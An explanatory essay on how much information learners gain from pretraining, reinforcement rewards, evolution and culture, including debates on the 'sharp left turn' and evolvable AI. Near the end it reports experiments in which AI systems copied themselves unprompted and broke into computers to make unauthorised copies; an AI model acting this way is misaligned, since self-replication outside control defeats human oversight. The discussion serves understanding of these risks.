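During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program compares this prediction with the actual text. The loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability was one in eight, the loss is three bits.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much a model can learn from each token. He estimates that it can learn at most 16 bits per token early in pretraining, enough to pick one token out of about 65,000. He puts the figure at about three bits for most of the run.

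However, the model didn't necessarily learn those three bits just because it failed to predict them. For example, nobody can predict the name of a character in a new story, and knowing it won't help with the next book. A better measure of what the model has learned uses the loss curve, which plots the loss against the amount of text the model has seen.

A model can be used to compress its own training text as it learns. Each token takes as many bits to encode as the loss at that moment, so the total length of the compressed text is the area under the loss curve. If the finished model had encoded the whole text, the length would have been the final loss times the number of tokens. The difference between the two lengths is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and it estimates how much information the model learned from the text.

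Here is an example with invented numbers. A model reads 100 billion tokens once and finishes with a loss of 3 bits per token.

- Over the first billion tokens the loss averages 5 bits, which is 2 above the final value. That contributes 2 billion bits.
- Over the next 9 billion it averages 3.5 bits, which contributes 4.5 billion.
- Over the last 90 billion it averages 3.1 bits, which contributes 9 billion.

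The total is 15.5 billion bits, or about 0.16 bits per token, roughly a twentieth of Ord's figure. More than half of it comes from the last part of the curve, which would look almost flat on a graph.

The measure is rough. An inefficient training method keeps the loss high for longer and so inflates the area, even if the finished model has learned no more. The measure also leaves out passages that the model memorises but that never improve its predictions of later text.

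The exact saving is easier to calculate for an artificial language, such as the one in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026). Each sequence has six symbols from a set of 60, so a model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode one. In one version of the language, only two million sequences obey the rules, so a model that has learned the rules perfectly needs 20.9 bits, a saving of 14.5 bits per sequence.

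Whatever a model learns has to fit into its parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of models by training them on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the model in the example would need at least 4.3 billion parameters to hold its 15.5 billion bits.

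Other measurements are lower. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), earlier experiments with artificial facts gave two bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and one bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in small networks memorising random labels. There doesn't seem to be a single constant, since the result depends on what the network has to store and how often it sees the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

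These measurements weaken a check that Ord makes on his figure of three bits per token. He assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which he counts as 3 × 10¹³ bits, or about 30 bits each, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives three bits of capacity per token, and he is surprised by how well this matches his figure. But at 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity falls to 0.36 bits per token, so the match was probably a coincidence.

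### What a reward is worth

Turing argued in 1950 that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". The child would end up "very sore indeed". He concluded that a learning machine also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give it orders. Pretraining on text is also an unemotional channel, though it carries far more information than any he described.

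One bit per reward is the most that a pass-or-fail result can provide. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the average is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, each attempt gives the learner exactly one bit of information. At 1%, the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or 0.081 bits, so the learner needs about 12 attempts to gain one bit. Nearly every attempt fails, and because failure is so predictable, each failure provides only 0.0145 bits.

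Each attempt can also be expensive. Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* puts the two problems into one equation:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Reinforcement learning does badly on both terms. A model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one reward, and that reward provides at most one bit. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text would supply up to 30,000 bits by Ord's figure, or about 1,600 by the area measure in the invented example. Even the lower number is about 20,000 times as much as a pass-or-fail result provides at a 1% success rate.

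A guessing game shows how the kind of feedback affects learning speed. A learner who has to learn a number between 1 and 1,024 needs to be told it only once. Finding it takes about ten guesses with hints of "too high" or "too low", and about 500 on average if the teacher says only "right" or "wrong". *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs on a similar task, where learning from the stated answer beat learning from rewards, as the theory predicts.

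Yet reinforcement learning has become one of the main ways to improve language models. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge describes at first accepting Ord's reasoning and then finding the method's growing success "pretty mysterious".

How fast a machine learns depends partly on which bits of information it gets, because some are far more useful than others. Most of the information in a text concerns wording, names and other details that have little to do with whether a claim is correct, whereas a reward concerns exactly what the developers want. For example, a model could learn to predict all the punctuation in a thousand published proofs and still fail to distinguish its own valid proofs from its invalid ones.

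Bringing out an ability that pretraining has already produced may also take very few bits. If a model has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem and one of them works, ten bits are enough to identify it. That would fit the fine-tuning results, in which 60 kilobytes of scores or changes to 13 parameters made a large difference. If so, rewards work well for choosing among abilities a model already has, but poorly for building abilities from nothing.

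*sft v rl* (2025), a round-up of the debate, collects two further replies. Rishabh Agarwal argued that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. This fits the formula, since the first success carries about 20 bits and the second 3.3. The average per attempt is low only because the valuable successes are rare. Susan Zhang argued that the limit of about one bit per attempt comes from giving a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. If the developers also reward intermediate steps, the information can grow with the length of the attempt, but someone then has to judge those steps, which is often the hard part.

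### Letting a language model suggest the mutations

If rewards are uninformative because success is rare, better guesses should make them more informative. Suppose a random edit to a computer program improves it one time in a million, while a language model's edit improves it one time in ten. The formula gives 0.00002 bits per test for the random edit and 0.47 for the language model's edit, more than 20,000 times as much. These success rates are invented, but they illustrate why researchers have combined language models with selection.

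The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It keeps a collection of programs with their scores. In each round, it gives some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes changes. A separate program then runs and scores the new versions, and the best join the collection. The language model's weights need not change, because the improvement accumulates in the programs.

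AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. Google also used it on practical problems. One rule it found for assigning work to computers recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

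Later in 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and found better ones for several. The Japanese company Sakana AI built a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, designed to use fewer trials. ShinkaEvolve set a record for packing 26 circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs.

These systems come closer than gradient descent to the intelligent experimenter Turing had in mind. The language model can make sensible suggestions because it has learned from much human mathematics and code, but many of them are wrong, so selection is still necessary. These systems also depend on a program that can score proposals quickly and is hard to exploit.

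### Bits about different things

The hypothetical training run took in 15.5 billion bits. At 600 bits per generation, the limit Hledík and colleagues calculated using human-like figures for a population, selection would need about 26 million generations to take in as much. A real training run takes weeks or months, so by this comparison the machine seems far faster.

But the two totals describe different things. A genome holds information about what helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, including how to build a body from a single cell, while a language model's weights hold information about which words tend to follow which others. There is no way to convert bits of one kind into an equivalent number of the other, so having more of one does not make up for lacking the other.

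The comparison also leaves out the work that went into the training text. People made the observations, ran the experiments, threw away most of their bad ideas and wrote down what was left. A model may learn a compound's boiling point from a few tokens, while the chemist who first measured it had to make the compound. Much of the machine's speed comes from training on answers that people took a long time to find. A system that learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, has less of this advantage, although it usually starts from a model already trained on text.

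New knowledge about the physical world often has to come from experiments, which can take a long time however fast the computer is. AlphaEvolve can get a score for a program as soon as a computer has run it, but a plant breeder has to wait for the harvest to learn how a new variety yields in the field. Better suggestions about which varieties to try could reduce the number the breeder has to test, and so the number of seasons, but each season would take as long as before.

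## What each generation of learners passes on to the next

The progress of a line of learners depends on how much each one passes on, as well as on how fast it learns. A plant breeder can keep a notebook, so that a successor who reads it need not repeat the old trials and can start from the best varieties so far. When a wolf learns where elk cross a river, cubs that never follow it there have to find the crossing for themselves. Genes, culture and copied software can carry very different amounts of information from one generation to the next.

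### What fits in a genome

The human genome can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells and at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. A complete wiring list would have to identify the cell at the far end of each synapse. Identifying one cell out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

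Very small animals have genomes large enough to specify every connection between their nerve cells. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells, which allows about 91,000 possible connections. Recording whether each one exists would take about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome, with about 100 million letters, can hold 200 million bits.

Human genes can't contain a wiring diagram of the brain, so they must contain something more like rules for growing the connections. For a brain with 1,000 types of cell, a table of which types connect to which would take only a million bits. Such rules can produce a lot of ready-made behaviour. For example, a foal can stand within hours of birth. But the rules can't include the French for "river", and what a person learns by changing individual synapses has practically no way into their children's DNA. In machine learning terms, genes supply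 a prior, and each generation has to learn the rest again.

### How learning can guide selection

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that what animals learn can affect how their species evolves. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a small simulation to show how.

Each simulated animal has 20 brain connections, and each connection can be right or wrong. An animal gains something only if all 20 are right, so 19 are worth no more than none. Every connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. One sets the connection correctly, one sets it wrongly, and one leaves it open for learning. In the first generation of 1,000 animals, about a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are open. Each animal then gets 1,000 tries at guessing its open connections and stops if it finds the right combination. Its expected number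 of offspring is proportional to

1 + 19n / 1,000

where n is the number of tries it has left. An animal born with all 20 connections right scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1.

Without learning, an animal would have to be born with the whole combination. A random genome has about one chance in a million (2²⁰) of containing it, so a population of 1,000 would take about a thousand generations to produce one that does. Even then, that animal would have to mate with one that lacked it, and mixing their genes would probably break up the combination.

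An animal that can learn needs only to have no wrong genes and not too many open ones. About three animals in 1,000 have no wrong genes. Most of these have too many open connections to guess in 1,000 tries, but about one animal in 1,800 overall succeeds, so the first success should come within a few generations. An animal that succeeds on its 200th try has 800 left and scores 16.2, so it leaves about 16 times as many offspring as its neighbours. Its young inherit some of the genes that made the answer learnable, but not the answer itself, and over the generations the wrong versions die out. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes that would otherwise be useless.

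The open versions last much longer. An animal with two open connections needs four tries on average, which reduces its number of offspring by less than 0.5%, so selection against the last few open genes is very weak. Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the simulation showed how easily selection favours the ability to learn, rather than the Baldwin effect, which by their definition requires a learned behaviour to become fixed in the genes. The surviving open genes support their argument because those connections still have to be learned.

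The set-up is also about as favourable to learning as it could be. Partial answers are worth nothing, so selection alone cannot build up the right combination gradually, and the animal recognises that combination as soon as it finds it. In problems where 19 correct connections are better than 18, selection can make progress without learning.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) reports a similar experiment with neural networks that learn by gradient descent. In each generation, every network trained briefly, and the three that did best afterwards became parents. The children received their parents' weights from before training, plus a little random noise, so they inherited nothing their parents had learned.

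The main task was to associate things with their attributes (a canary can grow, move, fly and sing). A network with no evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to learn it. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed 148, but the evolved networks were no better at the task before training. The same was true on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. Before training, an evolved network kept the pole up for about five time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with about seven for a network that had not evolved.

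This method used far more training than it saved any one learner. If 100 networks train for 100 passes in each of 4,000 generations, they use 40 million passes in total, and each later learner needs about 1,450 fewer. Nearly 28,000 learners would have to benefit before the passes saved matched the passes used. A species can have that many descendants, but a company that wants one trained network would do better to train it directly.

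The experiment leaves two large gaps. Midler and Pan Vazquez measured the speed-up only on the task the networks had evolved to learn, and their networks inherited a complete set of weights, which no genome could hold for a human brain. They cite earlier work that compressed the inherited information to imitate the genomic bottleneck and also found faster learning. But in that work, parents passed on weights they had learned. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life.

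### Culture and Pope's calculation

Hinton and Nowlan's animals all learn alone. Belew (1990) added the most minimal form of culture to their model to explore what culture is good for. Human culture is far richer. A child can learn that a mushroom is poisonous without eating it, and a student can spend an afternoon learning a theorem that took years to discover.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimated how much faster this makes things. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes

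2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in a generation. Natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture, that still leaves about 126,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The weak step is Pope's assumption that one update to a brain is worth one generation of selection. He thinks this is probably unfair to the brain, but in one generation of selection, thousands of animals test thousands of genomes. With the human-sized figures of Hledík and colleagues, selection could add up to 600 bits per generation. If each brain update is worth one bit, the lasting part of one person's learning is 126,000 bits, and culture is about 210 times as fast as that limit. If an update is worth a hundredth of a bit, culture is only about twice as fast. But if selection adds about one bit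 per generation, as Worden believed, then updates worth one bit each give Pope's answer again.

Pope also compares one person's learning with the evolution of a whole species, which makes culture look slower than it is. The total would be 10,000 times as large if 10,000 people each contributed something different, but people mostly learn what their neighbours also know, such as how to walk and speak the local language. Nobody knows how much is left after removing the overlap, and the share that survives, one in 10,000, is also an assumption.

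History gives a rougher but safer check. The last 10,000 years contain about 400 human generations. At 600 bits each, selection could have added 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about the size of a 5,000-word plain text file. In the same period, people went from the first farms to space stations. Bits of genetic information and engineering knowledge are not interchangeable, and the limit is higher for larger populations, so this comparison doesn't give a ratio either. But it is very hard to explain most of that progress by genetic change. Pope is right that culture is much faster, though the factor of 100,000 is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

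### Would AI repeat the human jump?

Pope made the calculation to answer an argument by Nate Soares. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some AI system will at some point start to work well far outside the situations it trained on, perhaps well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and cites humans as a precedent, because natural selection never selected people for skill at rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon. On measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight an animal can carry, he writes, the record of life on Earth turns sharply upwards when humans arrive.

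Separately from his claim about speed, Soares predicts that an AI's good behaviour will fail to keep up with its abilities, much as people still enjoy sex but invented condoms to avoid having children. He expects the jump in abilities because he thinks many different kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that has begun to absorb them should keep improving in all areas. He doesn't think the system has to redesign itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

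Soares anticipated the objection that humans owe their success to culture but chose not to argue the point. Pope argues it at length. He says that in most species, each animal makes billions of small improvements to its own brain, which are lost when it dies. Only a slight change in the balance of genes lasts, so nearly all of the improvement in each generation disappears. Once humans could pass on even a small share of what they learned, they could suddenly use learning that had previously been lost. Pope attributes humans' rapid advance to this change, which didn't require a sudden improvement in brains.

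Pope adds that AI training has no such waste to recover. Developers put most of their computation into one large model, rather than training a billion small ones, deleting them all, and then slightly adjusting the design. Trial runs can use little computation, since OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth or less of its computation. Developers often start each new model from scratch, which throws away earlier training, but earlier models were much smaller. If each model takes four times as much computation as the one before, all its predecessors together used only a third as much as the newest model. Even perfect reuse would therefore add only a third, which is useful but far less than a factor of 100,000.

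This is a persuasive account of why one particular jump happened, although Pope overstates the contrast with other animals. Many young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. Animals passed on some of what they learned long before humans existed, so having a way to pass things on can't alone explain the human jump.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that lasting progress needs people to produce and transmit ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's account covers only the transmission. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense, and they get better at this with practice. If an AI system moves from mostly passing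 ideas along to also producing, judging and building on them by itself, its abilities could grow a great deal, whether or not any bottleneck of the old kind exists.

Writing in early 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model did so to any significant degree. That is out of date, at least in mathematics. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a proposed resolution, announced by OpenAI in September 2026, of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 AI agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it in a computer-checkable form and verifying it. This is much like Byrnes's locked building, except that the group was larger and needed only about four and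 a half days. Mathematics suits this sort of work unusually well because a computer can check whether the final proof is right. Byrnes's harder cases are fields such as law, military strategy and running a business, where no such check exists.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to a different part of Pope's case, the conclusion that forecasters should not cite human evolution at all when they predict the pace of AI. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he calls that "quite a leap" and argues that the same standard would force people to discard almost every historical comparison, since the causes never match exactly. Pope replied that two cases can look alike and have completely distinct causes. He gave the example of a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn nothing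 about their own cars. Byrnes partly agrees with Pope. He thinks evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, and he instead compares AI developers to an imaginary designer who gives humans their brains and drives and comes back 100,000 years later to see what they have done.

Pope does not rule out very fast progress in AI. He describes two ways it could happen:

- AI systems contribute to AI research, which produces better AI systems, with a noticeable acceleration around the time their contributions exceed those of humans.
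- AI systems seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. A system that wanted to improve at bioengineering might run a rapid cycle of gathering and analysing biological data.

He expects either to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would put as much previously wasted effort to use. He also thinks researchers could study both in advance on existing systems. Byrnes objects that if new data were the real limit, one could track an AI's progress by counting its experiments, an idea he calls "complete nonsense". Some scientists gain far more lasting knowledge from each measurement than others because they have better ideas about what to measure.

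Both of Pope's routes also closely resemble culture, in which one generation prepares better lessons for the next, and he grants this for the second route. So Pope has a good answer to the claim that AI must jump because humans did, but his argument puts no upper limit on how fast AI can improve by other means.

### Copying weights

Copies of a neural network can pool what they learn because they have identical wiring, so a given weight does the same job in each. A training program can run 1,000 copies of a model on different machines, give each copy different text, average the changes that gradient descent computes for each, and apply that average to all of them, so every copy benefits from all 1,000 texts. People can't merge their knowledge this way, because the same fact sits in different synapses in each brain. Geoffrey Hinton, who simulated the Baldwin effect in 1987, has argued in recent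 years that this sharing gives digital intelligence a large advantage over biological intelligence.

Copying a model's weights can transfer information much faster than speech. At three bits per token, a 30-token sentence carries about 90 bits. A model with 10¹² weights that stores 3.6 bits in each, the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, can hold as much information as 40 billion such sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need more than 6,000 years to say that many. At 16 bits per weight, the file of weights takes under half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

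Copies of a model share every mistake and blind spot of the original, whereas a student may notice that the teacher is wrong. Pooling what the copies learn works best while they remain nearly identical. If two copies train separately for too long, their corresponding weights can take on different functions, and averaging them may produce a model that performs worse than either copy.

Weights also fit only the network they came from. When developers change a model's size or design, they often start again with random weights, and the new model can then inherit from its predecessors only through training data, including text that older models wrote. This cultural transmission is slower than copying weights, but it gives people a chance to leave out errors. *Instrumental succession* (2026) likens pretraining on human text to Lamarckian inheritance, since the model starts with patterns that people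 acquired during their lives. The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that people and models are very different, so a language model can inherit a description of how to ride a bicycle but not the ability to balance on one.

### What a model keeps after deployment

A person usually gets better at an office job over a year, but a deployed language model usually keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next, however many people it talks to. It does learn within a conversation. If someone explains a private system of abbreviations in a few lines, the model can use it correctly from then on. But this learning exists only in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account at once, and a new conversation starts with an empty one. Byrnes similarly writes that a person who realises a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, while the models available in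 early 2025 could do so only until the context ran out.

This is much like the bottleneck that Pope describes in animals, except that it occurs when the model is used rather than when it is trained. The model learns something, uses it, and then loses it. Recovering all of it might not be very valuable, since much of it matters to only one person, such as the details of their spreadsheet. But some of it must be useful to others, such as a fix for a common software fault that took the model two hours to find.

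Developers have begun to work around the problem. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), the major laboratories are investing heavily in agents that revise their own prompts, strategies, tools and memory, and in some cases even their parameters. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a file of notes. If it discovers that a test fails unless somebody restarts the server first, it can write this down and read it again next week. The notes survive the end of a conversation, and other agents can read them. But they are a poor substitute for practice, because the agent has to read them every time, they take up room in the context window, and reading about a skill seldom helps as much as acquiring it.

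Revision alone doesn't lead to steady progress either. The same paper reports that most systems trying to improve themselves without outside help level off quickly. An agent that checks its work with the same judgment that produced it tends to miss its own errors. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes agents had each other's findings to build on and a strict test at the end.

As of 2026, a model in use generally retained some written records but little new skill. The skill came later, if at all, when developers trained new weights on what the system had done. This training can be quick by biological standards, and every copy can receive the improvement at once, but people still decide what goes into it.

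### Inheriting improvements, and choosing which ones

Engineers who evolve robots can choose the kind of inheritance. In *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots*, each robot inherits a controller from its parents and improves it through practice. The system is Darwinian if offspring inherit the controller their parent started with, and Lamarckian if they inherit the improved one.

Lo and Zhao work out how much difference this makes. In their model, animals choose between two actions. Only one succeeds in each generation, and animals that chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, a lineage does best in the long run when 80% of its members choose it, because some members must survive the generations in which it fails. If a lineage splits evenly between the two actions, its growth factor per generation is about 18% smaller. Lo and Zhao ask how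 many generations a population needs to get close to the best behaviour after the environment changes.

Under Darwinian evolution, the population has to wait for animals that already behave correctly to take over, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, every lineage improves by learning and passes the improvement on, so the population doesn't have to wait for rare animals to spread. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution is the slowest.

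That ranking is by number of generations, but each variant also requires a test. In the most favourable case, the benefit of testing n variants grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 10 variants to 1,000 triples the benefit but takes 100 times as many tests. For hard problems, the benefit approaches a ceiling. A population could therefore reach a good solution in fewer generations and still use more computation.

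*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, warns that AI may soon undergo Darwinian evolution, in which systems copy themselves, the copies vary, and those that do well spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists the ways the three researchers think this could outpace biological evolution. A system could write learned improvements back into the form it passes on. Developers can already attach adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what a model does, and can merge two models into one. A language model could also search the internet for useful code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this with bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, and so don't have to wait for the right mutation.

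How dangerous this would be depends on whether people control selection. Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the tests and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which variants spread without that control. The second has a precedent in Tierra, a digital world from more than 30 years ago in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared that avoided the resource-intensive work of copying themselves by using their neighbours' code.

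The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already drawn much the same distinction in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which compares current AI development to domestication. Companies and customers want obedient and helpful systems, so selection favours those traits and does not reward selfishness. They accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies the comparison to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as a step towards open-ended evolution. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Improvements accumulate, but humans chose the coding tests that decide which agents leave offspring, and Boudry compares this to breeding corn.

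Müller and colleagues answer that a cow bred for milk does not become harder to fence in, but an AI system bred for intelligence may. They add that thousands of people now copy and modify publicly available models for many purposes, which looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that chess programs have grown far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control, and that medieval farmers also had no central plan but still produced domestic crops. The reply about crops is stronger, because selection by many people with different aims is still breeding. Chess programs are weak evidence because a program that can only choose chess moves has no way to escape control.

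Both sides agree that the most important question is whether AI systems begin to reproduce outside human control. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly instructed to, and others in which models broke into computers and made unauthorised copies there. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve. Copying alone isn't evolution either, since the copies must also vary, pass on their differences and compete over many rounds. But such copying does meet one condition for it, reproduction outside human control, which domestication is supposed to prevent.

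They also argue that breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and a rare but catastrophic fault may never show up in a test. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked that way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Those breeders also worked slowly, one litter at a time, and had years to notice a bad temperament. Lo and Zhao's model shows why the pace matters. When the test rewards slightly the wrong behaviour, a population that inherits its improvements keeps getting better scores while its real performance stays below what it could have been. Testing more variants only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection on actual results can correct the error, but it may take a long time.

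## Forecasts drawn from evolution's time and computation

Several forecasters have tried to use the history of life to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Some looked at how long evolution took to get from the first nerve cells to people, and how much faster engineers seem to be making the same progress. Others estimated how much computation evolution used and when computers could supply as much. Both approaches require a conversion from biology to engineering, and these conversions are much less certain than the dates suggest.

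### Ten million times faster

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known comparison of elapsed time. In *Robots*, he wrote that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, while the processing power of robot controllers doubled every year or two. Those rates imply that controllers doubled 7.5 million to 15 million times as fast. In *Rise of the Robots*, he put the speed-up at 10 million, which corresponds to doubling every 18 months.

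Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, reached the same number another way. Evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first animals with nervous systems to animals with brains like a guppy's, and self-contained robots made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, robots would match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in 35 years and reach human level in 2038.

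Both versions mostly compare hardware. Moravec rated a robot as guppy-like mainly because its computer could do about as much processing as he thought a guppy's brain did. A robot doesn't learn anything by getting a computer twice as fast, and chip makers achieved those doublings largely for customers outside robotics. The factor of 10 million is therefore the ratio between how fast chips improved and how fast brains grew, and it does not predict how quickly a robot will learn a task such as climbing stairs.

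Moravec's figure for the human brain came from the retina, because programmers already knew how to do part of its job. A retina detects edges or movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from the retina's computation gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that machines costing about $1,000 would reach this level in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second. Instructions and floating-point operations are not quite equivalent, but the forecast was very close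 for one made 27 years earlier.

His dates for robots were much worse. He expected that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2003 he moved the date to 2020, but robots that can do almost any simple chore were not in ordinary use by either date. He had also tentatively predicted that in 2010 a small vacuum cleaner would map a home, recharge itself and empty its own dustbag, and iRobot began selling one in 2018. When 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, it planned for people to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned, so his original date for the larger robots was at least 15 years too early. Investors clearly expect more soon, and Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, lists "physical AI" among the year's main themes.

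Moravec forecast human-level machines for 2040, which is 14 years away, but machines may match human intellectual abilities sooner. He expected robots to gain abilities in the order that evolution produced them, starting with reptile-like chores, then learning like a mouse's, and finally abstract reasoning. But by September 2026, AI agents were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, while dusting a living room was still difficult for robots.

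Moravec had explained why this might happen. Selection improved animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but calculation was irrelevant to survival, so people are bad at it and a simple machine can beat them. He applied this argument to arithmetic but not to abstract thought in general. Language models could also learn abstract thought from a huge written record, but there is no comparable record of how it feels to handle objects.

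### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution's search. They counted nerve cells rather than animals, because testing the variants usually takes up most of an evolutionary program's computation, and testing a variant for intelligence plausibly means running its brain. Their estimate has four parts.

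1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that would make 10²⁴ neurons. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons.
3. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run 10⁹ times faster than life.
4. Simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOPS with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic electrical one. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, or about 10¹⁰. Models that treat groups of neurons together can get by with a hundredth or a thousandth of the simple figure, so about 1 at the lowest.

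Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end follows from the ingredients:

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴

But the lower end does not:

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴

That is a thousand times more than they report, perhaps because they subtracted the saving from the abstract models twice. The correction makes their conclusion stronger. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, the reported 10³¹ FLOPS was about 100 years away, and the corrected 10³⁴ was about 120.

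These figures are speeds for a run lasting one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range comes to a total of between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed but the same total.

Nobody would want to copy evolution this faithfully. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to avoid much of the waste:

- Natural selection was not aiming at intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before its learning pays off. An engineer can simply reward intelligence.
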